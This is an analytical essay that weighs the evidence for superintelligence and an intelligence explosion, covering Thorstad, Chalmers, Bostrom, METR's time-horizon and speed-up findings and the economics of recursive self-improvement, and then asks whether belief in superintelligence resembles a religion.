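A likelihood ratio of 891 is usually not hard to come by, according to the AI safety researcher Mark Xu in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*. He gives the example of a time somebody asked his name and he told them. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million, yet after hearing his answer the other person would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence showed that name. Those two words had therefore supplied a likelihood ratio of 20 million. As in Price's lottery, the evidence is this strong because hardly anyone who lied about his name would happen to choose that one.

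Xu cautions that when he works through Bayes' rule explicitly, he usually puts the likelihood ratio between 1/100 and 100, because if he has to calculate, the evidence probably isn't overwhelming. People believe a stranger who tells them his name without calculating, but they do calculate about superintelligence, so we should expect the ratios there to be modest.

Small ratios can multiply into a large one. Three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 10, turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into even odds. But if three newspapers print the same press release, the ratio of 10 counts once and the odds rise only to 1 to 100. Most cases lie between these two. Hearing a man give the same name to a second person is a little more evidence that the name is his, but a man using a false name would probably have repeated it too.

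The strength of evidence also depends on which claim it is meant to support. *weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, gives the example of a person who says no when asked whether he is evil, which it treats as weak evidence that he isn't evil but fairly strong evidence that he speaks English. Similarly, a program that writes good software is overwhelming evidence that machines can write software, but much weaker evidence that they will soon out-think everyone at everything.

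### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), gives the fullest argument that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't supplied the evidence it needs. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. By "extraordinary" he means that this claim has a low prior, which is the sense relevant to how much evidence it needs.

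He first shows how fast the growth would have to be. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates expect faster, hyperbolic growth, as in Roodman's model of the economy. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Real quantities that grow like this soon stop doing so. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

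Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. The easiest discoveries tend to be made first, so later ones take more work. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Bottlenecks can also hold up the whole process, like the two slow hours in the ten-hour project. There are physical limits too, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

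His last reason is that better hardware has produced little gain in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, performance rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

The weak point here is the scale used to measure progress. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means winning odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' level. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no natural unit, so "linear" progress can be slow or fast depending on the scale. Thorstad is right, though, that people who speak of a thousandfold increase in intelligence should explain what that would mean.

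Thorstad also lists the maxim about extraordinary claims as the first of five separate reasons for doubt. But such growth is improbable beforehand mostly because of the other four, which include physical limits and good ideas becoming harder to find. Using them both to set a low prior and as further evidence would count them twice. He also never says how low the prior is, so a defender can't tell how much evidence would satisfy him. In the abstract of an earlier version, Thorstad (2022), *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published abstract he calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

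### Chalmers, Bostrom and the returns on research

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010. His central premise, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor will be 117 times as intelligent as the original. As evidence, Chalmers argued that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was not so different from an average person, yet he designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

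Thorstad answers that Chalmers's example is only one case, from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both replies seem right, and the example gives hardly any reason to think that the proportion would hold for fifty generations.

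Bostrom's version is easier to test. He says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Write I for the machine's intelligence, and suppose the machine does its own design work, so that effort is proportional to I. If the difficulty stays constant, then dI/dt = kI, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the difficulty falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², and the solution is

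I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kI₀). Everything depends on whether the difficulty falls. Bostrom argued from Moore's law that it had, on the assumption that computers had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. The eighteenfold rise in effort shows that the difficulty of improving chips had been going up.

Rising difficulty does not rule out an explosion. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the return on reinvested thinking, and Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether that return is above or below one for software. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the research that AI can do, but needs 1.5 times as much research as the last doubling. Progress then speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If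 the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9, then 6.75, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad has to show that the research needed for each doubling grows faster than the research AI can do.

Computing bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the defenders. AI research requires experiments, and a million digital researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run them on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra research labour can replace extra computing, but economists have since described their findings as inconclusive.

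### Tests and time horizons

Thorstad wrote before most of the relevant evidence existed. This evidence supports the claim that superintelligence is near only if we would be more likely to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The website Clearer Thinking gives the example of suspecting that your partner Molly is cheating. Her wearing a watch is consistent with that, but it isn't evidence for it, because she would be just as likely to wear one if she were faithful.

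AI models' test scores have risen very quickly. Thorstad himself suggested measuring intelligence with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that tests how well a system learns something new. When ARC Prize, which runs the tests, released a third version in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5% on puzzles that people can solve. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the organisation's standard set-up, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory-management features. We would expect scores like these if superintelligence were near, but we might also see them if developers had simply become very good at training machines for any task with a checkable answer. Computers have been beating people at such tasks since the days of chess programs.

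METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours, an increase of about four doublings in 13 months.

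METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and those are the measurements of most interest here. A correction in March 2026 had also lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Even a perfect measurement would cover only tasks with clear instructions and success criteria, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision. Newport's remark that coding models struggle to produce much beyond basic demonstrations may have been fair when he made it, but even with these limits, the results show that it is badly out of date.

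### What the companies report about themselves

For an intelligence explosion, the relevant skill is AI research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), collects several more such figures. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and that staff in a survey thought Claude made them about four times as productive. Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers about how to proceed with AI research 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a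 hundredfold in six months.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which need investors to believe that their products are powerful and would probably publish impressive figures whether or not superintelligence was near. Anthropic's four figures are also closer to one piece of evidence than four. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a machine that writes eight times as much code may write more than anyone needs. OpenAI's figure deserves a little more weight, since computing is expensive and companies don't usually use it for show, but a hundredfold increase from almost nothing can still be small.

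A witness is more believable when he says something against his interest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

OpenAI may have since gone further. According to a personal blog post called *2027*, its system card of 17 November 2026 rated a new model "High" for self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level as roughly equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which would be very useful but is far short of superintelligence.

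### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic has set itself a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, and it then let METR check. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that METR spent 11 weeks with internal test scores, training data and staff interviews. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee.

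This is the best evidence so far for a feedback loop, because an outsider looked at the raw data, but it has real weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell its shares to the public. The finding covers only "well-specified tasks", on which progress is easiest to measure. If 80% of the added speed came from AI, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7, not 2.

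Critics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* suspect that Anthropic's enormous spending on computing explains the progress better. The Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, from Știrile ProTV, quotes METR as saying it is confident that the speed-up doesn't come from a faster increase in the computing used for training. That doesn't rule out the computing used for experiments, the bottleneck that worries the economists. Știrile ProTV also reports METR's warning that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the main stages of training entirely on its own.

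Rodriguez describes the line of test scores as suddenly becoming about twice as steep in October 2025. An explosion would make the line keep getting steeper. A single bend would also appear if Anthropic had adopted a very good tool and gained from it once. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish an explosion from a one-time gain.

### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this with a calculation. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. In their model this happens if

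**return on research × effect of AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1**

They estimate the first factor at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. They estimate the last at 6.5, using an index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to produce a gain of that size.

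The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity has only doubled, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% per point.

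Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. One estimate in their literature survey is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, it would be above 15%. The researchers think the effect is growing, and in a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

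They also warn that a loop can run for a while and then stall. AI may speed up only one part of the work. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do best where testing an idea takes few resources, as with better prompts, and worse in the main training of a model, where testing whether a change works at full scale takes many. Or AI may become superhuman at improving algorithms and mathematics while its judgement in messier matters lags behind. That would be a kind of explosion, but it would not produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in virtually all domains.

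### The sceptics' replies

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) finds no sign of an explosion so far. He reads the models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. This is the right kind of evidence to look for, because a system about to take over AI research should be getting better at it. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out after his essay, points the other way, but its finding concerns well-specified tasks, and real research often isn't well specified.

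Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense", because they would also have to improve their hardware and test themselves exhaustively in the real world. Live Science also describes an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds improving a language model and achieved modest gains. One would expect roughly that result at this stage whether or not Bentley is right.

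Newport calls self-improvement a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses believers from explaining how anyone would build the first machine good enough to start the process. That was a strong complaint in 2025, but by late 2026 it had at least a partial answer, because AI was doing much of the programming at a leading company and had probably sped up its research. Newport also said nobody knows how to make AI systems that can build new, cutting-edge systems on their own, and METR's warning about autonomous contributions suggests he is still right.

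One of Newport's readers answered his Tyrannosaurus joke by saying that a lecture on fences would be quite reasonable if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and many of them expected to succeed within 5 or 15 years. This is a good reply, but Davidson's prior already includes the money and the researchers, so they can't count again as new evidence.

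### Weighing the evidence claim by claim

The probabilities below are rough judgements that illustrate how much these considerations matter. "Near" means that someone builds a superintelligence by 2040.

| Observation by late 2026 | Probability if near | Probability if not near | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models master new tests within months and outgrow METR's time-horizon tasks | 80% | 35% | 2.3 |
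| AI companies report that AI does much of their research work | 95% | 70% | 1.4 |
| METR finds that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mostly because of AI | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| AI makes no major research contribution entirely alone, and the loop looks too weak to feed itself | 75% | 95% | 0.8 |

The product of the ratios is about 6, which is too high because the rows overlap. The same few models produced most of the results, and METR got its data from Anthropic. A ratio of about 4 seems more reasonable. It would raise a probability of 2% to 7.5%, and one of 10% to 31%. Someone who thinks test scores are almost no evidence about superintelligence could change the 35% in the first row to 70%, which lowers the product to about 3 even before allowing for overlap. A ratio in the hundreds would require results like these to be almost impossible unless superintelligence was near, which nobody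 has shown.

Most of this evidence supports the claim about arrival. Machines already do many things that people expected them to do only much later, so somebody who began with a moderate prior should now think superintelligence by 2040 a good deal more likely. The evidence adds little support for the claim that superintelligence is possible, because most people already had better reasons to accept that.

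The evidence for an intelligence explosion is weaker. AI does now seem to speed up AI research, but whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or faster is still an open question. The best available estimate puts this feedback loop below the strength needed for an explosion, though the inputs are uncertain enough that the true value could be above it.

The evidence gives little reason to believe or doubt that superintelligence will bring catastrophe or paradise. A higher score on a puzzle is about equally likely whether such a machine would be kind, indifferent or hostile. The speed of progress is somewhat relevant, because faster acceleration would leave people less time to put safeguards in place. Conversely, Thorstad argues that if machines improve slowly, those who predict catastrophe have to explain how a machine without overwhelming superiority could defeat everyone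 who had years to see it coming. No benchmark measures whether a machine could do that.

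## In what ways does belief in superintelligence resemble a religion?

Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion to warn people against it. Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail, often with some sympathy for the believers. Most of them wrote about the Singularity, the moment when machines rapidly overtake human intelligence, and about the hope that people will then live for ever inside computers. That hope resembles religion much more than the claim that somebody will build a superintelligence does.

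### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, gives the fullest account. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued from 1978 onwards that computers would soon surpass us. The table follows the longer comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

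| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil forces make good people suffer, and sin taints the body | Brains learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What puts it right | God defeats evil soon, as he always planned | Evolution, now working through technology, soon and inevitably produces far more intelligent machines |
| The new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A universe turned into one enormous thinking computer |
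| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A machine into which people copy, or "upload", their minds |
| The dead | Rise again | Return as near-perfect simulations |

According to *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019), even the order of events is similar. In the Book of Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec expects robots to keep people in comfort for a while before machines replace biological life.

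Geraci argues that these writers, nearly all of whom reject God, took the themes from their culture, where such themes carry authority. As evidence he points to Japan, where Shinto holds that trees, rocks and manufactured objects have spiritual power. When Japanese factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests often performed a ritual. The roboticist Minoru Asada says that people there see a machine as a friend or partner. If Geraci is right, the dream of escaping the body comes from Western religion and not from anything about computers, though two cultures are a small sample.

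Whether belief in superintelligence counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci borrows one from the historian David Chidester, who defines religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, easily qualifies, but the definition is so broad that many superhero comics would too. Chidester's other phrase, "authentic fake", is more useful. It describes something that is not a genuine religion but gives people a community and a sense of purpose, as a religion does.

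In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble argued that the connection between technology and religion was about a thousand years old. He thought two religious ideas first drove Western invention: that the apocalypse was near, and that knowledge could help recover what humanity lost in Eden. He devoted a chapter each to AI, atomic weapons, space exploration and genetic engineering. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that he may have reversed cause and effect. On this view, people wanted better tools anyway, and in a Christian society they gave Christian reasons to avoid being accused of worldliness or magic. Old texts can't easily settle this, since inventors would have written much the same thing whether they sincerely hoped to recover Eden or only wanted approval.

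Religious patterns also appear in movements that have no God. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, described millenarian impulses in many cultures in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008). He argued that revolutionary socialism and fascism made the same promises as religious movements, but in the name of science, the people or the state. He used the comparison to warn that such hopes and fears tend to make people overestimate or underestimate a danger, or become fatalistic about it. He wanted to remove those biases so that people could estimate the risk soberly.

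Writers have drawn similar parallels between religion and other movements. In 1945 Bertrand Russell published a dictionary for translating Marxism into Christianity, in which Marx was the Messiah, the proletariat the elect and the revolution the Second Coming. The historian Carlton Hayes called nationalism a religion, with flags to venerate and martyrs to remember. In 2003 the novelist Michael Crichton called environmentalism a religion too, with an Eden, a fall and a coming day of judgement. These examples suggest that such parallels are easy to find in any movement that expects a great change.

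### Is it a matter of faith?

A belief can also resemble religion in how people justify it. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that belief in the Singularity does. A fideist holds a belief on faith, without needing support from argument or observation. The Bringsjords examined the grounds people offer for believing in momentous, unseen things such as miracles. They found that belief in the Singularity had neither a rationalist argument (one from first principles) nor an empirical argument behind it. They doubted that anyone should take fideists seriously, and pointed out that even Pascal and Leibniz, both religious believers, thought fideism little better than wishful thinking.

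In a longer version, written with Paul Bello in 2012, they criticized Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument's first premise is that human-level AI will eventually arrive unless something prevents it. They replied that human brains might do computations that no ordinary computer could do even in principle, in which case no program on such a computer could ever match us. Nobody has proved that this is false, so the premise isn't certain. They also complained that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They concluded that people who expect the Singularity are relying on faith, but did not conclude that it won't happen.

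Two replies appeared alongside the chapter. Michael Anissimov, a futurist who believed in the Singularity, objected that decades of cognitive science count against brains with such powers, and that people who imagine them want humans to be special. But the chapter only supposed such brains, and its argument required only that they be possible. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, had a better answer. He said that reasoning from certainties is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future compare scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He readily admitted that some believers have a little faith, as entrepreneurs do. He also suggested that a machine able to pass as human in conversation, and running much faster than a brain, would be a weak form of superhuman intelligence.

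Vinge seems right. A premise can be probable without being certain, and someone who gives it a 90% chance because of what biologists know about brains isn't relying on faith. The charge is fairer against people who announced a date without explaining how they reached it. Few religious beliefs have faced a test like the one the critics proposed, which was a program that could write other programs from a simple mathematical description. Vinge thought the software of 2012 could come close to passing it, and AI models now do far harder programming every day.

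The philosopher Diane Proudfoot criticized a narrower claim, the promise of immortality as software, using an old problem about copies. Suppose someone scans Anna's brain and runs two copies of her on computers. The copies are two different people, so they can't both be Anna, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. But if neither copy is Anna when there are two, it is hard to see why a single copy would be. Proudfoot suggested that people believe in this kind of survival because it helps them manage their terror of death. She added that this motive doesn't disprove the Singularity, any more than it disproves religion.

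Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, replied that belief in an afterlife is so widespread that even a firm atheist absorbs it and may then try to give it a scientific form. He thought the likeness therefore needed no such psychological explanation. He dismissed the problem about copies as "analytic nitpicking" because scientists ignore distinctions that make no practical difference. He dismissed it too quickly, since anyone about to have her brain scanned and destroyed would care a great deal whether she would survive.

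### Doctrine

In the part of his talk headed "Religion 2.0", Idle Words' Cegłowski calls the idea "a clever hack". Committed atheists don't have to believe in God at the outset, because they imagine building one, and a programming mistake would give them the Devil instead. He later counts four ways in which superintelligence offers eternal life:

- It could invent medicine that keeps the body young for ever.
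- It could scan brains, including the frozen ones of the dead, and run them on a computer.
- It could rebuild dead people from other people's memories of them, or from their DNA.
- If we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it could restore us from a backup.

He asks what other belief system offers four kinds of scientifically proven immortality.

This fits Kurzweil and his followers very well. Newer enthusiasts make similar promises. According to *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), they say technology will repair a broken world, extend the body's life and free the mind from matter.

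The parallel with religion is much weaker for people who fear catastrophe. They expect an all-powerful being and an end of the world, but ancient apocalypses promised their readers that God would reward them and punish their persecutors. The machine that Yudkowsky fears would kill everyone, regardless of how they had lived. Some people who fear such a machine also hope for something like paradise if it can be given the right goals, and the parallel is closer for them.

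The clearest difference from religion is that forecasters of superintelligence say how it is supposed to happen. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci thinks that the religious parallels cast doubt on Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. But he concedes that improvements in computers can be graphed, which is at least a more promising basis for prediction than a religious vision. He also says that such graphs leave out surprises and economic limits.

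Forecasts of superintelligence also come with dates, some of which have passed. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that computer hardware would match the brain's capacity by 2010, and in 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a coordinated effort might bring about the Singularity by around 2016. The preachers William Miller and Harold Camping likewise set dates for Christ's return. Unlike theirs, Kurzweil's dates depend on measurable trends, so a slowdown in chip-making would give him a reason to change them.

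In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". Heaven quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who points out that people also announced the computer age and the internet age, but computers and the internet existed and AGI doesn't. "Conspiracy theory" is an odd name for belief in AGI, because such theories usually concern people who act in secret, and AI companies announce their plans publicly.

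The term AGI is vague, however. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* lists several incompatible accounts of it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Mark Zuckerberg says he has no short definition, and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used the ability to generate $100 billion in profit as its test. Someone who forecasts AGI without defining it can always say afterwards that it has arrived or is still on its way, but Davidson chose a definition, so his forecast can be proved wrong.

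### Psychology

Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in his fifties. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss and is certain that his father will be back. A Silicon Valley programmer who called himself "Reason" told an interviewer, "I will become a god!" The interviewer's essay, published in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026), also describes a "magical" sense, alongside this hope, that digital technology is out of control. It reports this attitude among programmers at Apple and Microsoft as early as 25 years ago.

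The wish to matter could explain why someone would believe that a machine is about to kill everyone they know, which fear of death can't. Cegłowski describes a "comic-book ethics" in which a few lone heroes save the world by being clever, and says that the technology industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman. People who think they are preventing human extinction, like cancer researchers, do get a sense of purpose from their work that most jobs don't provide.

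Hughes's warning about fatalism applies less than one might expect. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports on a study of beliefs about the end of the world and responses to threats including AI. The study found that people who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventing it. Those who fear superintelligence think companies control it, and they ask governments to stop those companies. Kurzweil, who treats the outcome as inevitable, is closer to the religious pattern, as are pessimists who think nothing can be done.

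Many people believe in superintelligence without much emotion. Someone might read a few forecasts, think superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and go back to work without seeing it as a saviour or feeling that they have a mission. Critics rarely quote such people because they are less interesting to interview.

### Community

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for seven movements they consider related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they argued that these movements share members, a vision of a technological utopia and roots in twentieth-century eugenics. A guide by Globaia quotes their evidence that Goertzel's version of cosmism looks forward to "future magic". It also describes how the rationalists formed a community around LessWrong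 to improve human reasoning, and how many of them decided that the best use of a well-trained mind was to work on AI.

These communities can look religious to an outsider. Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion, notes that people who want to perfect human reason, and who look down on "Goddists", still return to religious stories. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, much as sinners are punished in hell. But most LessWrong readers thought the argument was bad, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years. The ban probably did more than the argument to make the site look like a sect.

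Grouping seven movements under one label hides how much their members disagree. Some want to build superintelligence as soon as possible and others want to ban it. The science writer Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises technology billionaires for believing that technology will save humanity from every limit, including death, argues that the two sides have something in common. In an article for *The Atlantic* that Religion News Service quotes, he says that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict a solution to all our problems. That may be true, since companies certainly gain when people believe their products are all-powerful, but groups that serve the same interests can still hold opposite beliefs.

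The disagreements extend to fundamentals. Among Geraci's own examples, the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains, while Moravec expects them to leave their bodies behind. A 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* included essays by believers, though most of its contributors thought the Singularity was far off or impossible. Churches also split over doctrine, but no council decides what a believer in superintelligence must accept, and Hanson could attack Yudkowsky's reasoning on Yudkowsky's own page without anyone expelling him.

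Many people who build intelligent machines have never shared this enthusiasm. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Enthusiasm was more common among hobbyists, 30% of whom had read at least one of the books. Staff at today's leading AI companies are probably more involved than the roboticists were. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office when he was chief scientist. This resembles a revival meeting, although some sales teams also chant.

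### Institutions

A few organisations worship AI openly. Two of them, Way of the Future and Theta Noir, have received far more press coverage than their importance justifies. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded Way of the Future as a church. Epstein reports in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski told the American tax authorities it would promote the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it at the end of 2020, gave its money to a civil-rights organisation, and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. VoegelinView's *Technological Religions* describes Theta Noir, which uses ritual to prepare for a "superorganism born of code".

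Nothing in AI research comes close to the beliefs and practices of the Panacea Society, a full-fledged millenarian religion whose former home in Bedford, England, hosted a conference on AI and the apocalypse in 2018. Its founder, Mabel Barltrop, was supposedly the daughter of God, and its members believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. They kept a sealed box of prophecies that only a gathering of bishops could open, and posted squares of linen that Barltrop had breathed on to thousands of people who wanted healing. The last member, who was still waiting for Jesus to return, died in 2012.

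Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, looks more like a business school with an unusual reading list than a religious institution. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate course, and it ran ten-day programmes for executives on a NASA campus. A *Popular Science* reporter who visited decided that the students weren't "cultish". Charities run by believers in superintelligence are always asking for money, as Cegłowski complains, but so are hospitals and animal sanctuaries.

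The companies differ most from churches because they sell products that customers can test. Moravec, who was building warehouse robots, once told Geraci that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. A warehouse manager knows within a week whether a robot can find the right shelf, and a programmer soon learns whether a model can fix a bug, but a congregation can't check a promise of heaven that way. These tests cover only what machines can do now, though, and a company whose products work well can still be wrong about what it will build next. Geraci thought the leap from email software and robot navigation to godlike machines was larger than its advocates admitted.

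Religious people disagree about whether belief in superintelligence is a rival to their faith. In January 2025 the Vatican warned in *Antiqua et Nova* that some people may turn to AI in search of meaning, and that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and transhumanist, agrees with another writer that the Singularity is not in itself a religion, and that religious people can believe in it too.

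## Does the resemblance show that the belief is mistaken?

Even if belief in superintelligence resembled ancient apocalyptic beliefs as closely as Geraci thinks, a critic would need a further step to conclude that no superintelligence is coming. Critics seldom state that step, and the strength of their argument depends on what it is.

### What do false prophecies have in common?

An argument from analogy says that if two things are alike in some respects and one has a further feature, the other probably has it too. The number of likenesses matters less than whether they have anything to do with that feature. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the earth, they go round the sun, take their light from it and obey gravity. These likenesses are real, but whether anything lives on a planet depends on things like its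 temperature and chemistry, which Reid left out.

The critic compares people who forecast superintelligence with prophets of a new world, who also promised an all-powerful being, told people to act at once and asked for money. This resemblance doesn't show that the forecasts are probably false, as the critic concludes, because urgency and fundraising didn't make the prophecies false. Doctors who run a vaccination campaign during an epidemic also tell everyone to act now and ask for money. The prophecies failed, as Miller's did, because their sources had no connection with the events. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 because she believed that aliens were writing messages with her hand. Forecasts based on what machines can do don't share this defect, though they may fail for other reasons, such as a trend that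 stops.

Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words opens in 1945, when physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The fear resembled the apocalypse in Revelation, but they didn't need to consider that resemblance, because they could calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself. Cegłowski adds that they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for minds, which is a good reason to be less sure about superintelligence, whether or not the idea resembles religion.

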